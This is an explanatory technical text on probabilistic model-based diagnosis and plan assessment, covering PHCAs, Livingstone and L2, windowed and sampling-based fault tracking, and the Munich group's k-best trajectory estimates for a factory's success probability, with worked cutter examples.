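Writing down a transition probability for every pair of system states would be just as impossible, so modellers describe each component separately and let the program combine the descriptions. Williams and Gupta (1999) proposed hierarchical constraint automata as a compact way to do this for systems that mix hardware and software. *Mode Estimation of Model-Based Programs* (Williams, Chung and Gupta, 2001) presented the probabilistic version, the probabilistic hierarchical constraint automaton (PHCA).

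A PHCA is made up of *locations*, which are conditions that a component or program can be in. A primitive location has nothing inside it, while a composite location contains a smaller automaton. Some locations are start locations, which have probabilities if the starting condition is uncertain. A location can also carry a *constraint*, a statement that must be true while the location is active.

*Transitions* lead from a primitive location to one or more locations at the next time step. A transition may have a *guard*, a condition that must hold before it can occur. If the choice between several transitions is random, each has a probability. A *marking* is the set of locations active at one moment. It is the state of the whole automaton, so a trajectory is a sequence of markings.

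A drawing of the cutter as a PHCA has a box for the machining station, with three circles inside it labelled "working", "blunt" and "broken". The box is a composite location and the circles are primitive ones. A small arrow marks "working" as the start location. The constraint at "blunt" is that the station vibrates while it cuts, and the constraint at both "working" and "broken" is that it does not.

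An arrow runs from "working" to "blunt" with probability 0.1, and a loop at "working" has probability 0.9. Another arrow runs from "blunt" to "broken" with probability 0.3, and a loop at "blunt" has probability 0.7. All four transitions have the guard "the command is to cut". If the machine is idle, the cutter stays in its current location. "Broken" has only a loop, unless the modeller adds a command to replace the cutter, with an arrow back to "working".

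A second box represents the assembly station, with circles for "still" and "shaking". Another constraint links both boxes to the vibration sensor they share. Both boxes are active at once, so a typical marking includes "blunt" and "still". Each additional machine adds one box to the drawing but multiplies the number of possible markings.

### What Livingstone did on a spacecraft

*Mode estimation* means working out which mode every component is in as commands and readings arrive. Williams and Nayak built Livingstone to do this for spacecraft, using a simpler automaton without the hierarchy. Livingstone avoids the huge belief state by tracking only a few of the most probable states.

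At each step, Livingstone predicts what should follow from a state it is tracking if every component responds normally to the latest command. If the sensor readings match the prediction, the predicted state becomes the new estimate. If they don't, Livingstone looks for conflicts, as in circuit diagnosis, and uses them to find the most probable combination of component failures that explains the readings. For example, if the program opens a fuel valve and no thrust follows, Livingstone may diagnose the valve as stuck closed. The spacecraft can then use a different path to supply its other engine.

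Kurien and Nayak explain that such a severe shortcut usually works because the inside of a machine is far more predictable than the world around it. At each step, the normal response is much more probable than any failure, and when something fails, the sensors often reveal it at once.

On Deep Space One, Livingstone was part of Remote Agent, the software that planned and carried out the spacecraft's activities. The ground team simulated a failed electronics unit, a sensor giving false readings and a thruster stuck shut, and Remote Agent identified and handled all three. A successor, Livingstone 2, later diagnosed simulated faults on the satellite Earth Observing One. These flights showed that the method could run on board and recognise faults that engineers had chosen, but they are weak evidence about how often it would miss a real fault.

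### Symptoms that arrive late

Tracking only the most probable states goes wrong when a fault has no immediate effect. Kurien and Nayak illustrate this with a pump, two valves, and a valve driver, the electronic unit that passes commands to the valves. The program switches on the driver, commands it to open the valves, and then starts the pump. The driver failed when it was switched on, but the program has not detected this.

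Suppose the driver has a 0.01 chance of failing at that moment and each valve has a 0.01 chance of failing shut. A program that tracks one state keeps "driver on", with probability 0.99, and drops "driver failed". No fluid is flowing yet when the program sends the command to open the valves, so nothing contradicts this choice, and the program records both valves as open. When the pump starts, the sensors show pressure at the pump but no flow beyond the valves.

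The dropped state would have explained this. Starting from "driver on, valves open", the only remaining explanation is that both valves closed by themselves at the same moment. That has a probability of about 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the true explanation, a failed driver. The program therefore accepts the wrong explanation and may try to repair two working valves. With ten valves, the only explanation left would be that all ten had failed at once. If the model did not allow valves to close by themselves, no state would be left.

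The mistake comes from discarding the improbable state too early, and an exact belief state would avoid it. The probability of "driver failed" would stay at 0.01 until the pump started, and the missing flow would then raise it to about 0.99. Tracking two states would be enough in this example, but Kurien and Nayak point out that whatever fraction of the trajectories a program tracks, in some cases the true one is not among them.

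### Keeping whole trajectories

Kurien and Nayak's program L2 (Livingstone 2) keeps enough history to revise earlier conclusions about what happened. For each component at each step, it has a variable for whether the component responded normally or failed, and how it failed. Assigning every variable a value defines one trajectory. L2 lists trajectories from most to least probable and discards those that contradict the readings.

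This changes which conflicts the program finds. Livingstone has already fixed the driver's state as on, so the missing flow produces two conflicts with one member each: the first valve cannot be open, and neither can the second. Livingstone must therefore diagnose both valves as faulty. L2 can still revise the driver's earlier behaviour, so it finds that the driver and the first valve cannot both have responded normally, and that the same is true of the driver and the second valve. A single failure of the driver resolves both conflicts.

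L2 can revise its diagnosis as evidence arrives. If only the first valve has received a command and no flow follows, L2 may diagnose a fault in that valve. If the second valve then also fails to open, L2 changes the diagnosis to a fault in the driver. If resetting the driver does not help, L2 may instead diagnose that the valves were stuck all along, or that the driver's fault is permanent.

L2 uses *ranks* instead of exact probabilities. An event's rank is 0 for normal behaviour and higher for less plausible failures, and a trajectory's rank is the sum of its events' ranks. The driver's failure has rank 1 and the failure of both valves has rank 2. Engineers can often say which failure is more plausible even if they cannot give its probability, especially for a spacecraft with one-off parts. But ranks don't account for the combined probability of many improbable trajectories. If each step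 in rank stands for a factor of ten, twenty trajectories of rank 2 are together twice as probable as one of rank 1, yet L2 still puts the single trajectory first. This is a reasonable way to search for a fault when failures are very rare, but it does not give the probability that a plan succeeds.

There are soon too many possible trajectories to search. Ten components that can each either respond normally or fail have 1,024 combinations over one step and about 10¹⁵ over five. Checking even one trajectory requires a copy of the model for every step, and each copy of the Deep Space One model had 13,503 logical clauses. Kurien and Nayak reduced the number of clauses by adding, at each step, only the components that a command affects. In a model of a plant for making rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere, each step then added an average of 36 clauses to an initial 2,933.

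They also discarded older readings, and in their tests L2 kept them for only one step. Discarding readings never eliminates the true trajectory, but it can admit an "imposter", a trajectory that contradicts a discarded reading. The imposter remains a candidate until a later reading rules it out.

L2 was fast when failures were unrelated. On the fuel plant's model, which had 59 components, it took 0.19 seconds to find the eight trajectories that explained a flow failure at step 27. When an unrelated fault appeared five steps later, it diagnosed the whole history again in 0.08 seconds, because it had stored the conflicts from the earlier search. Repeated failures of the same devices took much longer to diagnose. In another run, the same flow failure occurred four times, with repairs in between. The fourth time, L2 spent 174 seconds generating 2,694 candidates and another 33 seconds rejecting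 all but eight. A modern processor would be much faster than the 550-megahertz Pentium used in these tests, but the time grew exponentially with the number of repeated failures, which are what an intermittent fault produces.

One way to limit the computation is to keep trajectories only over a window of the last *N* steps. Kurien and Nayak proposed summarising everything older in a single variable, but had not yet tested this. Mikaelian built a diagnostic program around such a window for PHCAs. Before the system starts running, her program turns the automaton into an optimisation problem over *N* steps. The automaton's rules become constraints that every trajectory must satisfy, and the transition probabilities determine how the trajectories rank. The program splits the problem into smaller, loosely connected parts to solve it faster. As commands and readings arrive, it lists the most probable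 trajectories and moves the window forward one step at a time.

The window has to be at least as long as the delay between a fault and its symptom. In the valve example, a window that reaches back to when the driver was switched on still includes the driver's failure as a possibility. A shorter window leads to the original mistake again, unless the failed driver is among the few states kept from before the window. Engineers therefore need a rough estimate of how long a fault can stay hidden, and each time step added for safety enlarges the search. The same kind of window can also extend into the future, as when the Munich group uses trajectories to estimate the probability that a plan succeeds.

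### When software is part of the system

A delayed symptom often comes from a program that needs time to process data. Mikaelian's example is a rover that navigates with a camera. A sensor measures the camera's voltage, and image-processing software checks whether each picture is corrupt. If the voltage reads zero, a model of the hardware alone gives three likely explanations: a failed camera, a weak battery, or a broken voltage sensor. The result of the image check arrives later, after the software has processed the picture. If the picture is good, the camera must have had power, so the most likely fault is in the voltage sensor.

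For example, suppose the priors are 0.01 for the camera, 0.02 for the battery and 0.01 for the sensor, and we consider only single faults. Before the image check, the sensor has a 25 per cent chance of being at fault. A good picture raises this to 100 per cent if the check is perfect, or to 77 per cent if the check passes one corrupt picture in ten.

Mikaelian's program does not look for bugs in the software, and she assumes that a separate mechanism handles any that appear while the system is running. The program therefore treats the image check as reliable unless the modeller adds a fault model for it. Without one, a silent fault in the check would lead the program to conclude, with too much confidence, that the voltage sensor is faulty.

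The PHCA suits software because programs have stages within stages and often do several things at once. A camera's "on" location, for example, can contain an automaton that moves from initialising to taking a picture. A guard can depend on values that a command sets directly or on facts that the program deduces from other constraints. Mikaelian tested her method on models of Earth Observing One and of SPHERES, small satellites that MIT built to fly in formation. Martin Sachenbacher, later a member of the Munich group, supplied the program that solved the optimisation problems.

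The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why software and hardware belong in one model. According to the leading hypothesis, a touchdown sensor gave false signals during the descent, so the software shut down the engine before the lander reached the ground. Mikaelian notes that the system did not detect the sensor fault and that the software had no protection against it.

### Tracking faults by sampling

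A *particle filter* approximates the belief state with a random sample instead of a list of the most probable states. Each particle in the sample is one guess at the complete state. At every step, the program moves each particle at random according to the transition probabilities and weights it by how well it predicts the new reading. It then draws a new sample in which heavily weighted particles appear more often.

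If 1,000 particles represent the factory's cutter and all are sharp before the second cut, about 100 go blunt during it. Given the vibration, each blunt particle has a weight of 1 and each sharp one a weight of 0.1, for totals of 100 and 90. The estimated probability of a blunt cutter is therefore 100/190, or 0.53, as in the exact calculation. The method also handles quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or wear, which an automaton has to divide into a few modes. *36th International Conference on Principles of Diagnosis and Resilient Systems* (Quinones-Grueiro, Biswas and Pill, 2025) includes work that uses a particle filter to predict a system's remaining useful life.

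Rare faults cause much the same trouble here as in Livingstone. If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at a given step, then nine times out of ten none of 1,000 particles will contain it. A program can put the fault into a tenth of the particles and reduce their weights to compensate. This helps if the symptom appears at once. If it appears several steps later, the program will probably have dropped those low-weight particles when it drew its next sample, unless it was written to keep them.

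### Leaving time to a separate monitor

A *dynamic Bayesian network* represents time with a copy of every variable for each time step and arrows from one step to the next. Such networks require a lot of computation and do not scale well. Kulkarni and Schumann (2025), in *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, instead propose using a separate program to check conditions that involve time and giving the results to an ordinary Bayesian network as evidence about faults. They demonstrate the design on a drone's electric powertrain.

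The separate program is R2U2, a tool for monitoring hardware and software that Rozier and Schumann describe in *R2U2*. Engineers write its conditions in *temporal logic*, a formal language for describing order and timing. A condition for a drone might be that the motor current falls within two seconds of the throttle closing. R2U2 checks the incoming signals against this rule. The network then needs only a node for whether the rule held, rather than a copy of the motor for every fraction of a second. In earlier work on unmanned aircraft, Schumann put the monitoring on a separate programmable chip that could only read signals, which avoided the cost of certifying the flight software again.

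The saving depends on an engineer knowing in advance which patterns matter. For example, a rule that compares the command to open a valve with the later flow would catch the failed valve driver. L2 can derive the delayed effect without such a rule, from its models of the driver and the valves, but its search is much larger.

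## Estimating a plan's success from the most likely behaviours

Paul Maier, Martin Sachenbacher, Thomas Rühr and Lukas Kuhn built a program for plan assessment in 2009 and tried it on a model of the Munich factory. The program extends the diagnostic search for past trajectories to the end of the plan, lists only the most probable trajectories, and estimates the plan's chance of success from those.

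### Defining the problem

A plan assessment problem consists of a system model M, a plan, the plan's goal G, and the observations o from the start of the schedule up to now. The model has to give the probability of each next state and the probability of each reading in a given state. Maier and colleagues define plan assessment as finding a lower bound p_l and an upper bound p_u such that

p_l ≤ Pr(G | o, M) ≤ p_u

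with p_l as large and p_u as small as possible. If the program can calculate the probability exactly, the two bounds are equal.

The quantity in the middle is the plan success probability. If θ stands for a trajectory, its definition is

Pr(G | o, M) = [sum of Pr(θ, o) over the trajectories that achieve the goal] / [sum of Pr(θ, o) over all trajectories]

Here Pr(θ, o) is the joint probability that the system follows θ and produces the readings o. It is zero for any trajectory that contradicts the readings, so only trajectories that fit them count. The denominator equals Pr(o), the probability of the readings, and dividing by it applies Bayes' rule.

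A trajectory achieves the goal if its last state does. The program can therefore detect damage in the middle of the plan only if the last state records it, so the Munich model represents products as well as machines. In the model's simplest form, each product has an automaton with the locations "not processed", "finished" and "faulty", and can reach "finished" only if every action on it was free of faults.

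### From a factory model to a list of trajectories

The program starts from the schedule, which determines which machines and products the model must include and which machine can damage which product at each moment. Each machine is a PHCA, the kind of automaton described earlier for the cutter. Maier and Sachenbacher link a station to a product only while the station is working on it, so a broken cutter can spoil only the product in the machining station.

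The program then translates the automaton into a *constraint optimisation problem*, as Mikaelian's diagnostic program does. Such a problem has variables and constraints, and each constraint assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of values of a few variables. The score of a complete assignment is the product of the numbers that the constraints give it. A hard constraint uses only 0, which forbids a combination, and 1, which permits it, while a soft constraint can also use any number in between.

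In the factory's problem, each location has one variable per time step, whose value is either "marked" or "unmarked". A soft constraint gives 0.9 to a sharp cutter staying sharp during a cut and 0.1 to it going blunt. A hard constraint gives 0 to any assignment in which the sensor registers a vibration but neither station vibrates. When the model, plan and readings are encoded this way, an assignment's score is the joint probability Pr(θ, o) of one trajectory.

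The translation needs extra variables because a violated constraint rules out only one location in an automaton but the whole assignment in an optimisation problem. Copying the rule "the station vibrates" directly from the location "blunt" would forbid every trajectory without a vibration, including those in which the cutter is sharp. In *Integrating Model-based Diagnosis and Prognosis in Autonomous Production*, Maier, Sachenbacher and colleagues therefore give each location a variable at each time step that records whether its constraint holds. The cutter can then be in "blunt" only if the station vibrates.

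The plan and the readings also become constraints, such as "the command at step 1 is to cut" and "the sensor registers a vibration at step 2". The goal does not become a constraint, because requiring a flawless product would remove every failed trajectory from the denominator, and the estimate would be 1 for any plan that could succeed.

The group's modified version of the solver toolbar then searches for the best assignments. It first calculates an upper bound on how probable each partial trajectory could be once completed. A* search always extends the partial trajectory with the highest bound, so it finds complete trajectories in order from most to least probable. Keeping only the *k* most probable trajectories is called *k-best enumeration*. For a plan that cuts, assembles and cuts again, with a vibration during assembly, the most probable trajectory has a sharp cutter throughout and a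 harmless shake at the assembly station.

The program finally divides the total probability of the successful trajectories on the list by the total for the whole list:

estimate = [sum of Pr(θ, o) over the listed successes] / [sum of Pr(θ, o) over all k listed trajectories]

The program can translate the model in advance. Only the plan, the readings and the search have to wait until the factory is running.

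Diagnosis and prediction take place in a single search. In *Constraint-Based Integration of Plan Tracking and Prognosis for Autonomous Production*, Maier, Sachenbacher and colleagues (2009) explain that a separate diagnosis would usually have to drop the less probable faults before the program processed the plan, even if the plan relied heavily on one of the affected components. With a single search, the program narrows down the possible faults and behaviours only once, after taking the future into account. The present can lie anywhere in the period searched. If it lies at the end, the search only diagnoses, and if at the start, it only predicts.

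### The cutter worked out by hand

The prototype model is small enough to check without a solver. The figures below come from a hand calculation using its probabilities and are not results from the Munich papers.

A sharp cutter has a 0.1 chance of going blunt during each cut. A blunt cutter always vibrates, even when the machining station is idle, and has a 0.5 chance of breaking at each later cut. The assembly station has a 0.2 chance of shaking harmlessly. The plan is to cut the maze, assemble it, and then make between one and four cuts for the robot arm. The sensor registers a vibration during assembly.

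Starting with a sharp cutter, the two possible explanations have these joint probabilities with the vibration:

Pr(blunt, vibration) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

Pr(sharp, vibration) = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

The vibration therefore has a probability of 0.28, and the posterior probability that the cutter is blunt is 0.10/0.28 = 0.357. A blunt cutter survives each further cut with probability 0.5. A sharp cutter always survives the next cut, because it has to go blunt before it can break, but it may break at the one after. Weighting the two cases by 0.357 and 0.643 gives the plan success probability:

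| Further cuts | Success if the cutter is blunt | Success if it is sharp | Success given the vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

A plan with two further cuts has a success probability of 0.88 without a sensor. Detecting a vibration lowers it to 0.70, while detecting none raises it to 0.95 because that rules out a blunt cutter.

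The same answer follows from listing trajectories. Seven of them fit the vibration when there are two further cuts:

| Cutter during assembly | First further cut | Second further cut | Pr(θ, o) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Stays sharp | Stays sharp | 0.1458 | Success |
| Blunt | Breaks | Already broken | 0.0500 | Failure |
| Blunt | Survives | Breaks | 0.0250 | Failure |
| Blunt | Survives | Survives | 0.0250 | Success |
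| Sharp | Stays sharp | Goes blunt | 0.0162 | Success |
| Sharp | Goes blunt | Survives | 0.0090 | Success |
| Sharp | Goes blunt | Breaks | 0.0090 | Failure |

The seven probabilities add up to 0.28, as they should, and the four for successes add up to 0.196. Dividing 0.196 by 0.28 gives 0.70 again.

### Estimates and hard bounds

If the program lists fewer than seven trajectories, the estimate depends on where the list stops:

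| k | Estimate | Hard bounds with Pr(o) replaced by 1 | Hard bounds with Pr(o) = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.15 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.17 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.700 | 0.20 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 0.70 |

Including more trajectories can make the estimate worse. Its error is 0.005 at k = 4 but 0.014 at k = 5. At k = 3 the estimate is either 0.66 or 0.77, depending on which of two equally probable trajectories the solver finds first. An engineer cannot judge the error by whether the estimate has settled, since the next trajectory may change it again.

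Hard bounds avoid this problem because they make no guess about the trajectories that are missing from the list. Even if all of those fail, the listed successes still count, so the success probability is at least

[sum of Pr(θ, o) over the listed successes] / Pr(o)

If all the missing trajectories succeed, only the listed failures count against the plan, so the success probability is at most

1 − [sum of Pr(θ, o) over the listed failures] / Pr(o)

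Both formulas require Pr(o), which is unavailable unless the program has listed every trajectory or calculated Pr(o) another way. Maier and colleagues replace it with 1. The bounds remain valid because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the replacement can only lower the lower bound and raise the upper one. At k = 4, the listed successes total 0.1708 and the listed failures 0.075, which gives bounds of 0.17 and 0.93. With the true Pr(o) of 0.28, the bounds are 0.61 and 0.73.

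When Pr(o) is replaced by 1, the bounds remain wide however many trajectories the program lists. Even with all seven listed, they are 0.20 and 0.92, a gap of 0.72, which is 1 minus Pr(o). A longer record of observations widens the gap further. Ten independent readings with a probability of 0.28 each have a joint probability of about three in a million, so the bounds would be almost exactly 0 and 1.

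If the program has Pr(o), the gap between the bounds equals the share of the probability missing from the list, which is 12 per cent at k = 4. Calculating Pr(o) for the cutter takes two multiplications and an addition. In a large factory, it requires adding up the probabilities of all the behaviours that could have produced the readings so far, which is as hard as keeping an exact belief state. But it doesn't require predicting future behaviour, so it may be feasible early in a long plan.

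The Munich group did not find a useful bound on the estimate's error. Maier and colleagues conjectured that each additional trajectory provides less information than the one before. If so, they might have been able to use a bound from research on sensor placement. A year later, Maier and Sachenbacher still described meaningful hard bounds as an open problem. By then the group had turned to random sampling, which gives statistical bounds instead.

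### When a short list misleads

Maier and colleagues give a counterexample to their own method. Suppose that a plan can unfold in 100 ways. Ten of them have a probability of 0.02 each and fail, and the other 90 have a probability of about 0.009 each and succeed. The plan's probability of success is therefore 0.8, but the ten most likely ways all fail, so the estimate is 0 at k = 10 and only 0.64 at k = 50.

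The error is more dangerous when the successes and failures in the example are swapped. A plan with ten strong successes and 90 weak failures has a success probability of 0.2, but the estimate at k = 10 is 1. An operator who trusted this estimate would continue with a plan that fails four times out of five.

The method suits systems in which one normal course of events is much more probable than anything else. Maier and colleagues argue that a factory is rigid enough to meet this condition. Whether it does depends on how often components fail and how long the plan is. If a fault has a 0.001 chance of occurring at each step, the probability of a faultless run is still 0.90 after 100 steps. The prototype's cutter has a 0.1 chance of going blunt at each cut, so the probability that it stays sharp falls below one half after seven cuts.

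The estimate of risk can be poor even when the normal trajectory is dominant. Suppose that the fault in the 100-step plan ruins the product whenever it occurs. There are then 100 failed trajectories, one for each step at which the fault could occur, each with a probability of about 0.001. With k = 11, the list contains the faultless trajectory and ten of the failures. The estimated chance of failure is 1.1 per cent, but the true figure is 9.5 per cent. The estimate correctly indicates that the plan will probably succeed, but it understates the risk by a factor of almost nine.

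Irrelevant detail in the model can also distort the estimate. When the cutter is blunt, it makes no difference to the product whether the assembly station is also shaking, and the table of seven trajectories leaves this detail out. In the full prototype model, shaking and not shaking are separate trajectories, which brings the total to ten. This agrees with the published results, in which ten trajectories were enough for the exact answer with two further cuts and five were not. The exact answer is 0.70 either way, but the estimate at k = 2 rises from 0.745 to 0.785 because the most probable failure is split into parts of 0.04 and 0.01.

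Searching the past and future together can split trajectories in the same way. The vibration has only two diagnoses, a blunt cutter and a sharp one. A program that kept both and predicted exactly from each would get 0.70 immediately. The joint search divides the two diagnoses among seven futures and has to list all seven to guarantee the answer. The joint search is better when there are too many diagnoses to keep, or when exact prediction from each would take too long.

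### Wear and temperature

A real cutter wears and heats up gradually, but a PHCA has only discrete locations. In *Diagnosis and Fault-Adaptive Control for Mechatronic Systems using Hybrid Constraint Automata*, Maier and Sachenbacher extended the automaton with quantities that change continuously according to differential equations. A hot tool, for example, cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and that of its surroundings. They then converted these equations into an ordinary PHCA to use the same solver.

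The conversion divides the temperature scale into cells, each of which becomes a location. A separate program works out which temperatures the tool can reach from a given cell within one time step. The probability of moving to another cell is the share of the reachable range that lies in that cell. Suppose the cells are 10 degrees wide, the surroundings are at 20 degrees, and the tool keeps 60 per cent of its excess heat over one step. A tool between 50 and 60 degrees then cools to between 38 and 44 degrees. A third of that range lies in the cell from 30 to 40 and two thirds in the cell from 40 to 50, so these fractions are the transition probabilities.

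These probabilities are approximate because they treat all temperatures in the reachable region as equally likely. If the cells are too wide, the model also allows trajectories that no real tool could follow. Narrower cells reduce this problem but spread the probability over many more trajectories, each less likely, and k-best enumeration works worst in that case. Maier and colleagues reported that they had to find the number of cells by trial and error, and they left continuous behaviour out of the factory prototype.

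### What the experiments found

The first experiments used a very small version of the factory, with two stations, a schedule of at most six steps, and a single combined product that failed only if the cutter broke. The number of cuts after the vibration ranged from zero to four, which gave optimisation problems with about 240 to 640 variables and 240 to 670 constraints.

The researchers also varied how much computation the solver did to set its optimistic limits before starting the search. The table shows the time and peak memory for k = 10 on a computer with a 2.2 GHz dual-core processor and 2 GB of memory. They stopped any run that used more than 1 GB.

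| Further cuts | Least preparation | Medium preparation | Most preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s, 14 MB | 0.3 s, 7 MB | 0.6 s, 8 MB |
| 2 | 0.2 s, 43 MB | 0.5 s, 15 MB | 3.8 s, 27 MB |
| 3 | Out of memory | 0.6 s, 36 MB | 6.6 s, 46 MB |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.9 s, 65 MB | 9.6 s, 69 MB |

The amount of preparation affected the running time much more than the length of the list did. With four further cuts and medium preparation, going from one trajectory to ten increased the time only from 0.8 to 0.9 seconds, although memory use rose from 32 to 65 megabytes. In an earlier test, Maier and colleagues listed the 25 most likely trajectories in about five seconds. The result was exact because the list included every trajectory with a probability above zero. In all these tests, the estimated success probability fell as the plan used the suspect machine more often. Short lists tended to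 make the estimate too optimistic, but the researchers warned that short lists could make it too pessimistic in other systems.

Maier and Sachenbacher later gave the maze and the robot arm separate models and assessed a nine-step schedule with about 1,200 variables. The maze had a success probability of 1.0 for every length of list. The estimates for the arm were much less reliable:

| Trajectories listed | Arm's success probability | Solving time |
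|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.8 s |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.8 s |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.8 s |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.8 s |
| 10 | 0.65 | 2.0 s |
| All | 0.53 | 3.0 s |

Using four trajectories instead of two made the estimate worse, and with ten it was still 0.12 too high. An operator who required a 60 per cent chance of success would have continued given any of the estimates, but stopped given the exact figure. Computing the exact figure took only about a second longer.

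These experiments show that the method can distinguish a product at risk from a safe one. They provide little evidence about whether its probabilities would match the share of arms made without defects, because the vibration was hypothetical and the researchers compared each estimate with the exact probability computed from the same model. If the real cutter broke less often than the model assumed, that exact probability would be wrong too.

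Maier and Sachenbacher lengthened the schedule by repeating actions and could solve problems of up to 14 steps before the computer ran out of memory. They expected that adjusting the solver might add one or two steps. The work grows exponentially with the number of steps multiplied by the number of machines and products. If each further step doubled the memory required, a newer computer with 16 times as much memory would handle only four more steps. Maier and colleagues concluded that their method in its existing form was "unlikely to scale up to real application domains".

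### Moving a short window along the schedule

To assess longer schedules, Maier and Sachenbacher searched only a short window of steps at a time and moved it along the schedule, much as diagnostic programs do when they track past faults. Within each window, the program lists the k most probable trajectories. It then adds the probabilities of those that pass through the same state at the window's second time point and rescales the totals to sum to one. This gives an approximate belief state, from which the next window starts. When the window reaches the end of the plan, the program adds up the probabilities of the successful trajectories as before.

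The cutter with two further cuts can illustrate this, with a window that covers one cut. Four trajectories fit the vibration up to the end of the first further cut:

- The cutter is sharp and stays sharp (0.162).
- It is blunt and breaks (0.050).
- It is blunt and survives (0.050).
- It is sharp and goes blunt (0.018).

The last two both end with a blunt cutter, so the program combines them into a total of 0.068. After rescaling, the cutter is sharp with probability 0.58, blunt with probability 0.24 and broken with probability 0.18. Predicting the second cut from these figures gives the exact answer of 0.70. If the program keeps only three trajectories, it drops the case in which a sharp cutter goes blunt. The probability of a sharp cutter then rises to 0.62, and the final answer is 0.71.

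The error is small here, but the program drops more trajectories at every shift, so it can discard those containing a hidden fault before the symptom appears, as in the example of the failed valve driver. The original search over the whole schedule avoids this problem if its list is long enough.

In a preliminary test, the program assessed a 29-step schedule in 240 seconds. It moved a five-step window 24 times, and each search took between 4 and 10 seconds. There was no exact answer to compare the result with, because the search over the whole schedule had run out of memory on much shorter schedules. In tests with different window sizes and list lengths, the moving window gave the exact result whenever the list was long enough to include every possible trajectory, which required a length of about 80. With only one trajectory on the list, a longer window seemed to reduce the error.

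The moving window removes the exponential growth with schedule length, because a longer schedule only needs more shifts, but it doesn't remove the growth with the number of machines and products. The method was also much slower than a single search on schedules short enough for both, partly because the problem changes at every shift, so the solver had to repeat preparation it could otherwise have done before the factory started.

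The belief state that the program passes from one window to the next was a more serious difficulty. It becomes a single constraint over many location variables, which makes each search harder. With more than about 30 locations in the model, the solver could not load the problem. The two stations of the 2010 prototype have about 15 locations between them, so four such stations would be close to the limit. Maier and Sachenbacher suggested shortening the window or moving it several steps at a time. A different solver might also have helped, but they knew of no other that could list the k best solutions.

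## Sampling and exact calculation instead of the most likely behaviours

An estimate based on the most probable trajectories has no useful error bound, because calculating either hard bound requires the probability of the observations. In 2010 Maier and colleagues tried drawing trajectories at random instead. If a plan succeeds in 60 of 100 random trajectories that fit the observations, this result gives a range that probably contains the true success probability.

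For the cutter with two further cuts, a program runs the model forward 1,000 times, using random numbers to decide whether the cutter goes blunt or breaks and whether the assembly station shakes. The program keeps the runs in which the sensor registers a vibration during assembly, about 280, and discards the rest. About 196 of the 280 end with a good robot arm, so the estimated probability of a good arm is 196/280 = 0.70, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.64 to 0.75.

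This is a *binomial* interval, which applies to independent trials that all have the same chance of success. Halving its width takes four times as many trials. The number of runs needed depends on the probability of the readings, not on the number of possible trajectories. With ten independent readings like this one, only about one run in 340,000 would match them all, so a program that discards the rest would hardly ever get a usable trajectory.

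### A template for a class of factories

Maier and colleagues described their factory as a *Bayesian logic network*, a template from which a program builds an ordinary Bayesian network. *Bayesian Logic Networks (Extended Version)* (2011) defines such a template as a combination of local probability tables and rules in first-order logic. The tables and rules contain placeholders such as "any cutter" and "any maze".

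In the factory's template, a machining station has a failure probability of 0.03 and an assembly station 0.01. Under one rule, the force alarm goes off exactly when the assembly station is faulty or the maze it is working on is already damaged. For each new schedule, the program replaces the placeholders with the actual stations, mazes and times, so an engineer only has to write the template once.

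The researchers tried three hypothetical scenarios with two machining stations and one assembly station. Mazes 0 and 2 go through the first machining station, and Mazes 1 and 3 through the second. Scenario 1 has three mazes, nine time points and 310 nodes in its network. The only alarm goes off when the assembly station pushes pins into Maze 0. Scenarios 2 and 3 have four mazes, twelve time points and 520 nodes, and three of the mazes have already been through assembly. In Scenario 2 the alarm goes off for all three, and in Scenario 3 only for Mazes 0 and 2.

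The program produced these 95 per cent intervals for the success probabilities:

| Product | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 0 | 0.000 to 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.003 | 0.000 to 0.000 |
| Maze 1 | 0.587 to 0.606 | 0.000 to 0.003 | 1.000 to 1.000 |
| Maze 2 | 0.035 to 0.042 | 0.000 to 0.003 | 0.000 to 0.000 |
| Maze 3 | Not in the schedule | 0.002 to 0.011 | 0.908 to 0.918 |

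In scenario 3, the alarm for Maze 1 stays silent, so the assembly station works and the first machining station must have damaged the other two mazes. Maze 3 does not use that machining station, so its remaining risk is that one of the other two stations fails. In scenario 2, either the assembly station is faulty or both machining stations are. The first explanation is much more probable, but Maze 3 needs the assembly station and the second machining station, so it depends on a faulty station in both cases.

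Only scenario 1 is unclear, because Maze 1 is probably fine if the first machining station caused the alarm but will fail if the assembly station did. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping all production in scenario 2, finishing Maze 3 in scenario 3, and gathering more information in scenario 1.

They also calculated the exact probabilities for scenario 1. For Maze 1 the probability is 0.6041, which is within the interval of 0.587 to 0.606 from 10,000 samples. Sampling took about 6 seconds and the exact calculation took 59. With 100 samples the program took only 0.06 seconds, but the interval was wider, from 0.593 to 0.772. All 18 intervals reported for this scenario, at three sample sizes and two confidence levels, contain the exact value.

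### Three ways to draw the samples

Those 18 intervals came from *likelihood weighting*, which fixes the observed variables at their values, draws the others at random in the order of the network's arrows, and weights each sample by how probable it makes the observations. *Backward simulation* starts from the observations and draws their possible causes. When a random choice breaks a hard rule, *SampleSearch* backs up and changes it instead of discarding the whole sample.

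The table shows the samples and time each method needed before every maze's interval was at most 0.01 wide:

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood weighting | 36,800 in 22.4 s | 1,000 in 2.7 s | 11,800 in 21.5 s |
| Backward simulation | 37,280 in 7.0 s | 300 in 7.6 s | No usable samples |
| SampleSearch | 38,440 in 4.8 s | 660 in 0.2 s | 5,080 in 42.1 s |

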